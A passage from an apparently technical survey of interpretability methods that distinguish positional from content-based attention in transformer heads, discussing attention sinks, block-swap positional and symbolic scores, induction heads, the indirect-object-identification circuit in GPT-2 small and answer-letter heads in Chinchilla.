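$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

This ratio is 1 if all sequences have the same spacing, and about 0.09 if the spacings are spread evenly from 10 to 29. If the ratio is below one threshold, the trained model finds the answer at any combination of $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. If it is above another, the model fails on some sequences, even though it can be perfect on its training data. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens, so a task with more triggers needs more varied spacing.

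The proof covers a simplified one-layer model whose input at each position already includes the previous token, and whose two weight matrices are each trained with only one large step. Kawata and colleagues report a similar transition in experiments with standard training. We shouldn't apply their thresholds to an ordinary language model, but the result shows that perfect accuracy on evenly spaced data is compatible with either mechanism.

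Varied spacing doesn't always produce matching, either. In an informal experiment, a one-layer model was trained on sequences that repeated a block of 16 to 48 tokens. Its heads came to attend to a broad band of positions roughly one block back. The model's loss fell from about 5.7 to 2.8, so it had learned something about the repetition, but its induction score levelled off near 0.06. The model had an ordinary one-layer design, so the second head couldn't use the first head's output, and the model never formed an induction head.

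Templates create the same risk in models of any size. A model doesn't need to have learned a special rule for the template, because an existing head that attends a few tokens back may happen to attend to the answer.

Very unusual positions can cause the opposite error. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* reports that the same two-layer model gave B an average probability of 0.055 after "A B ... A" when the text began with its usual start marker. The probability fell to about 0.000007 when the marker was missing and the text began with the first A. A researcher who tested only that arrangement might conclude that the model had no induction head. Prompts should keep the start marker if the model saw one in training.

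### Attention sinks and the moved token

Absolute position and token identity are also hard to separate at the start of a text. An attention sink is a token that receives disproportionate attention from many later positions, largely regardless of its meaning. It is often the first token, because attention weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is useful. The first token is often also a special marker, so a head that attends to it could be responding to the position or to the marker.

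In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) replaced one token in otherwise identical texts with the end-of-sequence token, which separates documents in training data. They put it at the start, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and checked which token was then the strongest attention sink.

This comparison needs a correction for how many positions can attend to each token. The usual measure of a sink adds up the attention that token $j$ receives and divides by the text's length $n$. But a token can receive attention only from itself and later positions, so a late token gets a low value even if every position that can attend to it does so strongly. In a text of 512 tokens, the first token can receive attention from all 512 positions, while token 385 can receive it from only 128. If each of those positions gave its token a weight of 0.4, the usual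 measure would be 0.4 for the first token and 0.1 for token 385. Dividing by the number of available queries makes both 0.4:

$$\tilde m_j = \frac{1}{n-j+1} \sum_{i=j}^{n} A_{ij}.$$

The correction causes a problem near the end of the text. The last token can receive attention only from itself, so a head that attends to the current token would make the last token look like a perfect sink based on a single query. Kim and colleagues therefore considered only tokens followed by at least one eighth of the text.

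They ran the test on a standard model and on a version with a learned gate that scales down the attention heads' outputs. The table gives the share of evaluations in which the token of interest was the strongest sink. The token of interest is the ordinary first token in the first row and the end-of-sequence token in the others.

| Condition | Standard model | Gated model |
|---|---|---|
| No end-of-sequence token | 58% | 17% |
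| At the start | 93% | 71% |
| A quarter of the way through | 88% | 75% |
| Halfway through | 91% | 89% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 95% | 99% |

The sink mostly follows the marker. If only absolute position mattered, the first token would have stayed the strongest sink when the marker moved. Position still has some effect. In the standard model, the first token was usually the strongest sink when there was no marker. When the marker was elsewhere, the gradients reaching the first token's value vector, which indicate how strongly training would adjust that vector, were still around 25 to 29 times the average for other tokens.

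Kim and colleagues conclude that both position and token identity affect where the sink forms. Their comparison doesn't include an ordinary word inserted at the same places, which would show how much of the effect comes from the replacement itself. The marker also separates documents in training, so the model may treat it as the start of a new text, in which case the sink follows a learned sign of position.

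### Permuting the tokens in the gaps

Recency and the meaning of nearby words are two more confounds that often occur together. In natural text, the most recent match may also be surrounded by words related to the current topic. If a model selects that match, we can't tell whether it does so because the match is recent or because of the words around it.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) removed meaning from their prompts by building them from random tokens. Each prompt repeated a random anchor token several times, with a gap of random tokens after each occurrence, and ended with the anchor once more. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each token that had directly followed an anchor. In most conditions, they averaged over 5,000 prompts, each with a new anchor and new gap tokens.

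Some tokens are more probable than others in any context, and a single random prompt might put a common one after the last anchor. Averaging over many prompts removes this effect because each token appears equally often at every position in the gaps. Any remaining difference between early and late successors must come from their position in the prompt.

All seven models in the study gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed an anchor. Four were transformers, and three were recurrent or state-space models, which carry information forward in a running state. The effect of position varied. Mistral's model favoured these tokens near the end, and Falcon-Mamba favoured them near the beginning. Google's Gemma favoured the middle when the anchor appeared only a few times, and later positions as the number of repetitions grew. A researcher therefore can't assume that recency is the only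 positional preference to control for.

The design controls token identity but not distance, because all the gaps in a prompt have the same length. If each gap has $g$ tokens, the successor of the anchor $j$ repetitions before the final one lies $j(g+1)-1$ tokens back. With gaps of 10 tokens, the successors are always 10, 21, 32 and so on tokens back. A head that attended at one of those distances would add to the corresponding peak without matching the anchor. Varying the gap length between sets of prompts, as Bajaj and colleagues also did, helps distinguish matching from attention at a single fixed offset. Giving every gap in a prompt its own length would also remove the regular spacing.

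The second experiment makes recency conflict with the right answer. Each prompt contains five three-token episodes, with 200 random tokens between consecutive episodes. Each episode consists of its own context token, an anchor that all five share, and its own target. The prompt ends with one episode's context token and the anchor, and the model has to produce that episode's target. A model that always chose the successor of the most recent anchor would be right only for the fifth episode, and so would a head that matched only the anchor and preferred recent matches.

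Bajaj and colleagues averaged over 500 arrangements of the random tokens for each probe. The four transformers gave the highest probability to the correct target at most positions, so they used the context token as well as the anchor. They also gave some probability to the other targets, and in several models the correct target's lead was larger for episodes near the end. The design thus shows the separate contributions of recency and content to retrieval. Bajaj and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens are a simplified setting, and retrieval may differ in meaningful text.

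### Positional attention without precise position vectors

The converse error is to assume that a head whose attention depends on position must read precise position vectors. GPT-2 small, for example, has 1,024 learned position vectors and several previous-token heads. It would be natural to guess that such a head uses the current position's vector to find the previous position.

An informal experiment tested this by averaging the position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions shared one vector. A head using only those vectors could no longer distinguish the previous token from the others in its group. Yet the main previous-token heads, in the third, fourth and fifth layers, kept almost the same attention patterns. The model's output also hardly changed, and performance began to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100. A few heads, including two in the first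 layer, did depend on the differences that averaging removed.

The proposed explanation is that, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly averages over one more token at each successive position. Its output therefore contains information about order, which later heads can read from the residual stream.

If this is right, disturbing early attention should disturb the previous-token heads even when the position vectors are intact. In the first four layers, the experimenter stopped every fifth token from attending to the token before it. The clearest previous-token head, in the fifth layer, then lost its usual pattern.

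The account also explains how the earlier, less precise heads find the previous token. Near the current position, their attention scores rise towards later tokens. Since the model excludes all future tokens, the current token would have the highest score, but these heads give a low score to tokens that resemble the current one. This leaves the previous token with the highest score. The fifth-layer head seems to combine their signals, since its own scores peak directly at the previous token.

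To check this last step, the experimenter estimated the position information in the residual stream by running the model on one word repeated many times. Averaging that information in groups of ten greatly disrupted an early previous-token head, but the same change just before the fifth-layer head did little damage. This supports the view that the heads have different roles, though the explanation is based on a few heads in one model.

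It doesn't hold for every previous-token head. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* ran its two-layer model once with only position vectors and once with only token embeddings. The previous-token head attended almost entirely to the previous token in the first run and to the start marker in the second. Because this head is in the first layer, no earlier head could have supplied it with information about order, so it had to get this from the position vectors.

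Weaker positional preferences can remain without any position vectors. *'Recency bias' in an induction head* found that the induction head still attended more to recent random tokens after the vectors were removed entirely. The post suggests that the size of the first layer's outputs causes this. When a head averages $n$ unrelated vectors, they partly cancel, so the average shrinks as $n$ grows. The size of the output therefore varies with position, and the later head's scores can vary with it.

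*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) reports a related result for models in which some layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens and others attend to the whole text without position encoding. The models already had a bias toward recent tokens before training, and it grew with training and depth. The bias also appeared when the study replaced natural text with random tokens, so regularities of language can't be its only source.

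Removing or blurring position vectors tests where a head gets its information about position, so a head that passes may still attend by position. To test whether a head attends by content, the researcher moves the token and checks whether the head's attention follows it.

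## Scoring whether a head follows position or content

Moving a token and watching one head works well when the researcher already knows which token the head is supposed to follow. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) turns the same idea into two scores that a researcher can compute for every head in a model without first guessing what it does.

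### Definitions

The definitions use attention scores, which the softmax turns into weights. The query is the last token of a text, at position $n$. Let $x_j$ be the vector at an earlier position $j$, and let $s(x, j)$ be the score that the query would give to a vector $x$ at position $j$. In the original text, position $j$ has the score $s(x_j, j)$.

A head acts positionally on the text if rearranging the earlier vectors leaves the score at every position unchanged:

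$$s(x_k, j) = s(x_j, j) \quad \text{for all } j, k < n.$$

It acts symbolically if every vector keeps its score wherever it goes:

$$s(x_j, k) = s(x_j, j) \quad \text{for all } j, k < n.$$

Suppose three earlier positions have scores of 1, 5 and 2, and we swap the first two vectors. The scores stay at 1, 5 and 2 if the head is positional and become 5, 1 and 2 if it is symbolic.

Both definitions describe a head on a particular text and query, so the same head can be positional on one prompt and symbolic on another. For example, if all the earlier keys are identical, any rotary head acts positionally, because the keys differ only in position. A head without position encoding acts symbolically on every text, since its scores can't depend on $j$.

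### Why a head that does both attends uniformly

If a head acts both positionally and symbolically, then for any two earlier positions $j$ and $k$

$$s(x_j, j) = s(x_k, j) \quad \text{because the head is positional,}$$
$$s(x_k, j) = s(x_k, k) \quad \text{because it is symbolic.}$$

All earlier positions therefore have the same score, so the softmax gives them equal weight. The query's own position is not rearranged, so its weight can differ. Urrutia and colleagues call this the positional-symbolic exclusion principle.

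They also proved a version for heads that fit the definitions only approximately. Let $D_{\text{pos}}$ be the average of $(s(x_k, j) - s(x_j, j))^2$ over all pairs of earlier positions, and $D_{\text{sym}}$ the average of $(s(x_j, k) - s(x_j, j))^2$. Each is zero when the head fits the corresponding definition exactly. The variance of the scores on the original text then satisfies

$$\text{Var}(s) \le D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}}.$$

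The proof uses the same intermediate step, $s(x_k, j)$. The variance is half the average squared difference between two independently drawn scores, and $(a-b)^2 \le 2(a-c)^2 + 2(c-b)^2$ for any $c$.

In a long text, a head can have small values of both $D_{\text{sym}}$ and $D_{\text{pos}}$ and still concentrate its attention on one token. Suppose there are 1,000 earlier positions, one with a score of 10 and the rest with 0. The variance is only about 0.1, yet the softmax puts about 96% of the weight on one token. If the head is perfectly symbolic, $D_{\text{sym}}$ is 0 and $D_{\text{pos}}$ is only about 0.2, because nearly every rearrangement replaces one token that scores 0 with another. A practical measure has to give more weight to the rearrangements that move something the head attends to.

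### The block-swap scores

Urrutia and colleagues divide the text into blocks and use attention weights instead of the pre-softmax scores. They record $d_i$, the average weight that the last token gives to the tokens in block $i$. They then swap blocks $i$ and $j$, run the model again and record the averages at the same two positions, $d'_i$ and $d'_j$.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For one swap, the positional score compares the new pair with the old one, and the symbolic score compares it with the old pair reversed:

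$$P = \cos\big((d'_i, d'_j), (d_i, d_j)\big), \qquad S = \cos\big((d'_i, d'_j), (d_j, d_i)\big).$$

For example, let the blocks be single tokens with weights of 0.8 and 0.1, which become 0.15 and 0.75 after the swap. The positional score is

$$P = \frac{0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.75^2}\,\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.32.$$

Reversing the old pair gives a symbolic score of about 0.997, so the attention followed the token. The table adds less clear cases.

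| Weights before | Weights after | Positional | Symbolic | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1 | 0.15, 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.997 | Attention followed the token |
| 0.8, 0.1 | 0.75, 0.15 | 0.997 | 0.32 | Attention stayed in place |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | No preference to follow or keep |
| 0.6, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.80 | 1 | A mild preference followed the token |
| 0.8, 0.1 | 0.08, 0.01 | 1 | 0.25 | Most of the attention went elsewhere |

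The third row illustrates the exclusion principle, since equal weights count as both perfectly positional and perfectly symbolic. In the fourth, the head is fully symbolic but has a positional score of 0.80, because it prefers one token by only two to one. A high score therefore means little unless the researcher knows how sharp the attention pattern is. It helps to report the two scores with either the largest weight or the entropy, which is highest when attention is uniform.

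The last row shows a different weakness. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the weights, so a head whose attention to both blocks drops by nine tenths after the swap still scores as perfectly positional. Comparing the total weight on the two blocks before and after the swap would catch this.

The final scores are averages over many swaps, with each swap weighted in proportion to $e^{|d_i - d_j|/\tau}$, so swaps between blocks with very different attention count for more. At $\tau = 0.1$, a swap whose blocks differ by 0.7 counts about 1,000 times as much as one whose blocks differ by 0.01. At $\tau = 1$, it counts only about twice as much, so swaps between two blocks that receive little attention can push both scores up.

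The choice of which blocks to swap can also reverse the result. In "river candle glass horse. river candle glass", an induction head at the end attends to *horse*. Swapping only the words *horse* and *river* in the first list puts *river* after *glass*, so the head attends to *river*, still in fourth place. The head would score as positional even though it is matching correctly. Swapping "river candle" with "glass horse" instead keeps the matched word, *glass*, directly before *horse*, and the head's attention follows *horse* to second place. The two blocks should also have the same number of tokens, because otherwise the swap shifts any tokens between them.

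### Heads that need both kinds of information

Urrutia and colleagues proved that some tasks require one kind of behaviour from the head in a one-layer, one-head model. The model can't return the token at a requested position if its head acts symbolically. It also can't look up the entry for a given symbol if its head acts positionally and simply outputs the token it attends to most. Without that restriction on the output, the second result fails in an artificial counterexample they found, where an MLP after the head makes up for the missing match.

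In a third task, which is closer to induction, the symbol occurs more than once and the model has to return the entry from its last occurrence. A simple head can't solve this if it is purely positional or purely symbolic, but one head with two rotary frequencies can. One pair of numbers doesn't rotate and scores the match, while the other rotates slowly and adds $\cos(\theta(n-j))$, which is larger for more recent positions. If $\theta$ is small enough, this term favors the later of two matches but never scores a non-match above a match.

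Real induction heads can also prefer recent matches, so a head with an intermediate score may still be matching content. But the score is evidence that the head isn't only matching content.

### Results for Gemma 2 2B

Urrutia and colleagues applied the scores to Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers with 8 heads each. Each prompt had 256 blocks, each naming one person and a colour they like, and ended with a question about one of these people. The team asked about the person in each of nine evenly spaced blocks and made nine rearranged prompts for each question.

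Heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, and heads in late layers were more symbolic. The two scores were negatively correlated across heads, but the cosine formula produces much of that pattern by itself. If a head puts all its weight on one of the two blocks before the swap, then $P^2 + S^2 = 1$, so one score has to fall as the other rises. The correlation therefore adds little to the proof of the exclusion principle, though the paper presents it as strong support.

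The scores also depended on which pair the question asked about. Symbolic behaviour predominated for the first pair in the list, and the balance gradually reversed as the relevant pair moved towards the end. Always asking about the same pair could give a misleading profile of the model, so researchers should test several answer positions and report the scores for each separately.

The same study examined how heads use the rotary frequencies. Gemma's queries and keys have 256 numbers each, which form 128 rotating pairs, and a head's attention score is the sum of the pairs' contributions. The study treated each contribution as a separate head and found that slow rotations were associated with symbolic behaviour and moderately fast ones with positional behaviour. Some of the fastest had high scores on both measures and nearly uniform attention. The study reports the same link between frequency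 and behaviour in Llama and Qwen models.

This result extends to whole models what Barbero and colleagues saw in particular heads. A plausible cause is that a slowly rotating pair barely changes over a long stretch of text, so position hardly affects its contribution. To test this, Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models whose single head had only one rotary frequency. Models with slow rotation did badly at returning the token at a requested position, and models with fast rotation did badly at looking up a symbol.

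The result for the fastest pairs is harder to interpret. The fastest pair makes a full turn in just over six tokens, about the length of "Alice likes the color Red" with its line break, so averaging over a block could hide a strong dependence on position within it. A pair that contributes very little to the attention score would also look nearly uniform when isolated, whatever information it carries.

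The first head in layer 12, taken as a whole, scored fairly high on both measures. Most of the size of its vectors was in the slowest pairs, with some spread over intermediate ones, and the study attributes the two scores to this mixture. High scores on both measures can therefore come from a head that combines the two kinds of information without strongly preferring any block, or from one that uses neither.

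### Training on multihop tasks

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, used the scores to track heads during training. They trained a 12-layer rotary model with one head per layer on each of two tasks, using sequences of 17 tokens. In the number task, the last token gives the number of places to go back. If the token there is another number, the path goes back that many more places, and so on until it reaches a letter, after up to four hops. In the letter task, each token is a pair of characters, and the second character identifies the earlier pair to visit next.

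At the start of training, every head had high scores on both measures. The weights were random, attention was close to uniform and its entropy was high, so someone who looked only at the positional scores would have found positional heads everywhere. As accuracy approached its maximum, the heads became what the study calls pure, with one score high and the other low. (The entropy in its plots is rescaled separately for each layer, so it shows when a head became sharper but can't be used to compare sharpness between heads.)

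The model trained on numbers used positional heads to count back and symbolic heads to keep the retrieved letter until the final layer. The letter model used only symbolic heads. The number model learned one-hop problems first and longer ones later, as more positional heads appeared, whereas the letter model learned all four lengths at almost the same time.

This agreement in timing comes from one model per task, so it doesn't prove that pure heads cause the accuracy. The study also found that attending to the right position wasn't always enough in the number model. In one four-hop example, heads in two successive layers attended from the last token to the right position, but the letter they needed to copy wasn't there yet. A head in the next layer copied the letter after an earlier hop had brought it to that position.

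The two mechanisms should also perform differently on longer sequences. In the study's one-frequency construction for counting back, the correct position's attention score exceeds the runner-up's by at most $2\pi^2/n^2$, or about 0.07 for 17 tokens and 0.002 for 100. The margin shrinks because with more positions, it is harder to keep any two from having nearly the same rotation. Looking up a letter has no such limit if the pair doesn't rotate. When Urrutia and colleagues added irrelevant tokens before the answer, the trained letter model stayed above 90% accuracy at lengths up to 850, while the number model almost entirely failed on longer sequences. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap on one-hop versions with 32 tokens, scoring 99% on letters and 45% on numbers, but that doesn't identify the heads responsible, and counting may be harder for other reasons.

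### Position inside the vectors

The formal definitions rearrange the vectors that a head receives, while the block swap rearranges the text and reruns the whole model. The two are equivalent in the first layer of a rotary model, because each vector contains only information about its own token. They differ in GPT-2 small, where $s(x, j)$ depends on $j$ only through the vector $x_j$, which already contains position information. Every head in GPT-2 is therefore symbolic under the formal definition, even one that always attends to the previous token. The block swap would correctly identify that head as positional if one of the swapped blocks contained the previous token, because the position vectors stay in place when the words move.

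Later layers of rotary models have a similar problem, since earlier heads can write positional information into the residual stream. Suppose an earlier head marks Alice's pair as the fifth in the list, and a later head attends to whichever pair has that mark. The later head is symbolic with respect to its input, but it selects by place in the list. Its attention stays at the fifth place when the researcher swaps the text but follows the mark when the researcher swaps only the vectors entering that head, so running both tests would reveal the difference.

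Even together, the two tests can't show what the head writes. A head's attention pattern might count as symbolic in both because the head finds Alice's pair by name, but the head could still copy the pair's position, "fifth", to the end of the prompt. A later head could then use that position to fetch the colour.

### Text that can't be rearranged

Swapping blocks works for lists, but a proof or a chain of reasoning stops making sense when its parts change places. For such texts, a researcher can keep the original order and adjust statistically for position.

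In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote much more when their reasoning began with "Okay" than with "First". To find out where this influence acts, the researchers changed only the first token and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed at each later position. They also measured how much attention each position gave to the first token.

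Positions whose predictions were more sensitive to the first token also attended to it more, with an average rank correlation within a text of between 0.32 and 0.40. But the two quantities could be correlated simply because both fade later in the text. After Liu and colleagues removed the linear trend with position from both, the correlation was still between 0.25 and 0.38.

For ordinary linear correlations, the calculation is easy to write down. If $r_{ab}$ is the correlation between sensitivity and attention, and $r_{ap}$ and $r_{bp}$ are their correlations with position, the adjusted value is

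$$r_{ab \cdot p} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{ap}\,r_{bp}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ap}^2)(1 - r_{bp}^2)}}.$$

Suppose $r_{ab}$ is 0.36. If both quantities have a correlation of $-0.3$ with position, the adjusted value is about 0.30. If both have a correlation of $-0.6$, the adjusted value is zero, so the linear trends with position account for the whole association.

An adjustment like this is weaker than a swap because it removes only the pattern the researcher put into the formula. If both quantities drop steeply over the first 50 tokens and then level off, a straight line fits badly, and both will still be unusually high at the start after the adjustment. This concern applies here because Liu and colleagues found larger and more frequent peaks in sensitivity early in the text. Repeating the correlation without the first 50 tokens, or within short stretches of text, would be a useful check. The starts of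 sentences might also have both high sensitivity and high attention for reasons that no correction for position would remove.

Adjustment also depends on variation already in the data, so it can't help with a fixed template. A swap creates the missing cases. Because it changes the model's input, it also lets the researcher observe the effect on attention directly, which an adjusted correlation does not.

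Liu and colleagues then blocked attention to the first token at the most sensitive positions, which reduced the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96% on two sets of mathematics problems. Blocking it at every third position reduced the difference less, even though this affected more of the text. On programming problems, blocking at the sensitive positions was not consistently more effective than blocking at every third one. The intervention applied to all heads in all layers at once, so the results support a role for attention to the first token but don't identify a particular head.

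For heads in a model's first layer, the weights offer another way to separate position from content without moving any text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, approximated the attention of GPT-2 small's first-layer heads as

$$A_{ni} \approx \frac{p_i\,c(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\,c(x_j)},$$

where $p_i$ is the weight that position $i$ would get if all the tokens were the same, $c(x_i)$ depends on the token there, and the query is fixed. If two positions have $p$ values of 0.75 and 0.25, and their tokens have $c$ values of 1 and 6, the second gets two thirds of the attention despite its worse position. The product form follows from the fact that each key is roughly the sum of a token part and a position part, which the exponential in the softmax turns into a product.

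Gibson analysed six heads in detail, all with broad positional preferences. For these heads, the approximation typically put about 5% of the attention in the wrong places. In later layers, a key splits less neatly into its own token and its position.

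## Finding out which signal a head passes on

Position, treated so far mostly as a confound, can also be the information that one head passes to another. In that case, removing it from the prompts removes part of the mechanism. Attention patterns and block-swap scores can't settle which case applies, because they don't show what a head writes. A researcher can test this with activation patching, by replacing the head's output with its output on a prompt that differs from the original in one chosen property and checking which answer the model then prefers.

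### The S-inhibition heads

In the circuit for indirect object identification, name-mover heads attend from the end of "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" to *Mary* and copy the name. Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that make the name movers prefer *Mary* to *John*. One head at a time, they replaced only the head's contribution to the name movers' queries, using its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. This clearly lowered the logit difference between *Mary* and *John* for four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), called the S-inhibition heads. On average, these heads put 0.51 of their attention on the second *John*. When Wang and colleagues replaced all four contributions at once, the name movers attended more to the first *John*.

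The S-inhibition heads could have this effect in two ways. If their output contains the repeated name, it can make the name movers attend less to *John* wherever the name occurs. If it contains the position of the first *John*, it can make them attend less to that position, whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. Both signals lead the model to answer *Mary* on the ordinary sentence.

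To separate the signals, they changed the names, the order of the names, or both. They ran the model on each variant, saved the four heads' outputs, and patched them into a run on the original sentence. The table gives one example of each variant, but the averages cover 15 templates in both name orders. The score is always the logit of *Mary* minus that of *John*, the names in the original sentence.

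| Sentence that supplies the heads' outputs | Repeated name | Its place | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary ..., John gave (original) | John | first | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Bob ..., Alice gave | unrelated | first | 2.45 |
| When Mary and John ..., Mary gave | Mary | first | 1.77 |
| When Mary and John ..., John gave | John | second | −0.99 |
| When Bob and Alice ..., Alice gave | unrelated | second | −1.96 |
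| When John and Mary ..., Mary gave | Mary | second | −3.16 |

In the third row, the heads' outputs contain the wrong name to avoid but point to the right place, and the model still prefers *Mary*. In the fourth row, they contain the right name but point to the place where the original sentence has *Mary*, and the model slightly prefers *John*. When both signals are reversed, the name movers attend to *John* and copy it, and the preference for *John* is almost as strong as the original preference for *Mary*.

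Reversing the place lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, depending on the name. Changing the name from *John* to *Mary* lowers it by about 1.8 when the place is right and 2.2 when it is wrong. The two effects therefore nearly add up, and Wang and colleagues summarise them as

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}.$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original place and −1 for the other one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the reversed one. The average error is about 7% of the original logit difference. All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, and adding a constant of 0.28 reduces the average error to about 3%.

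These weights give position more than twice the influence of the name. However, an unrelated name removes the token signal, while the position signal can only be reversed because there are only two positions, so the 2.31 is half the effect of reversing it. The patches also covered all four heads together, so one head might carry mostly the name and another mostly the position.

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token heads and induction heads earlier in the circuit. When Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of both groups from sentences with the other name order, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences with different names in the same order produced less than 8% of the S-inhibition drop. These heads therefore pass on the position signal and very little information about the name. The S-inhibition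 heads may pick up the name directly from the second *John*, where the residual stream already contains it.

Another way to isolate position is to remove the differences between names. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gave all names the same averaged embedding in small models trained on this task. One head's attention pattern hardly changed, so it seems to depend on where the names are. But identical embeddings make every name match every other, which also removes the information about which name is repeated. The same architecture trained without position embeddings reached about 70% accuracy.

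The effect of a signal also depends on the heads that read it. *Detection Without Suppression* followed this task through the training of Pythia-160M, a small open model whose accuracy temporarily drops below chance and then recovers. During the dip, a linear classifier applied at the second *John* classified the name as repeated or not with 99% accuracy, though the same test already reached about 89% in an untrained model. Patching in a name that wasn't a repetition raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip and lowered it by 4.13 after the recovery. The repetition information was present both times, but during the dip it pushed the model towards the repeated name. The study also reports an effect of 0.000 for a patch at another position. That control is informative only if the position comes after the second name, because at any earlier position the two sentences may be identical,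 in which case the patch would change nothing.

### What "position" means in this circuit

Swapping *John* and *Mary* changes several things. The first *John* moves from the second token to the fourth, which puts it six tokens before the second *John* instead of eight. It also becomes the second name in the sentence and comes after "and" instead of before it. Any of these could be the position signal.

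Absolute position is the easiest signal to exclude. Wang and colleagues patched in the S-inhibition outputs from sentences with longer beginnings, and the logit difference went from 3.56 to 3.57. They expected the signal to be mostly the relative position of the two mentions of *John*. In a forum comment, Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, described it as a pointer from the second mention to the first but called the evidence "quite small". A longer beginning moves both mentions together, so it changes neither their distance nor their order and can't distinguish between the two.

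Nanda, in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, reports that the signal can also be patched between templates in which the names are at different absolute positions. He suggests that a model may keep track of ordinal positions such as "the second name in the sentence". As a rough check that models have such features, he gave GPT-2 small a fixed opening followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. He then trained a linear classifier on an early layer to predict, from a word's last token, which of the seven words it was. Even among tokens at the same absolute position, the classifier's guesses leaned towards the right word, most clearly for the first few words. Nanda lists several confounds, including that word number and absolute position were still correlated in the training data, and that a token that begins with a space is a one-word token, which makes a later word more likely. He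 also didn't test whether the model uses the information.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, identified the signal more specifically using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, which ideally each respond to one recognisable thing. The team removed features one at a time from the attention output of a layer that contains an induction head. The three features that mattered most for the logit difference all responded to repeated tokens that had earlier stood just before or after "and".

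Kissane and colleagues then tested this idea without the autoencoder. They took the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the name and replaced them with outputs from other prompts. In one experiment, the other prompts had random names, extra text at the front and extra text between the two mentions. This changed the name, its absolute position and the distance between mentions at once, yet the model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero. In the other experiment, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%.

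The first result is strong evidence against a pointer that counts tokens. The second is evidence against a pure "second name" signal, because the change to *alongside* shouldn't affect one. The attention pattern of the induction heads suggests how the signal could arise. From the second *John*, they attend to the token after the first *John*, which is *and* if *John* is the first name and *went* if it is the second. Passing on information about that token would be enough to distinguish the two cases. But the 43% doesn't rule out some ordinal signal as well, and *alongside* also changes the grammar of the clause.

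*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reached a related result for the name movers. In a sentence whose answer followed "and", the name movers found the answer using a feature that marks names after "and". They couldn't use this feature in the variant whose answer came first, so the two orders may rely on partly different mechanisms. Order also matters when both names occur twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that GPT-2 small then does better if the indirect object comes first, and that one early head attends mostly to whichever name comes first.

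### Answer letters in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Each prompt lists four answers labelled (A) to (D) and ends with "Answer: (". They found "correct letter heads", which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy its letter. Each label comes before its answer text, so the vector at the label can't contain information from that text. Other heads attend to the text of the right answer and supply the information that the correct letter heads use in their queries.

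Suppose the second answer is right. The query could then match "the second label" or "the letter B", and on normal prompts these are the same thing. (Some other heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, so a head of this kind would also look right on every question whose answer is B.)

Lieberum and colleagues first looked for the part of the queries and keys that distinguishes the four labels. They subtracted the average query and key and kept the three directions in which the remaining vectors varied most. Patching in attention computed from these three directions worked as well as using the full vectors. However, we can't infer what the directions mean from there being three of them, because the average vectors of any four labels fit into three dimensions once their common mean is subtracted.

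They then changed the prompts and tested whether the same three directions still worked.

- Different separators between the answers, or no introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
- With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which measures how much probability the model gives the right letter.
- With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla did the task poorly even without any intervention, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

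The three directions should have worked as well with random letters as with A to D if the heads used only the label's place in the list, and should have failed completely if the heads used only the letter. The partial recovery suggests that they use both. The result with numbers is weak evidence about the feature, because the model could hardly do the task.

With random letters, the queries and keys mostly pointed in similar directions to before but were shorter. An attention score is a product of the two, so halving the length of both reduces a score to a quarter. If the right label's score was 4 higher than another label's, this cuts the lead to 1, and the right label's attention weight falls from about 55 times the other's to less than 3 times. A head can therefore contain a general "Nth label" feature and still attend poorly when the labels are unfamiliar. Lieberum and colleagues also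 suggest that the model may have seen far more lists labelled A to D than lists with random letters.

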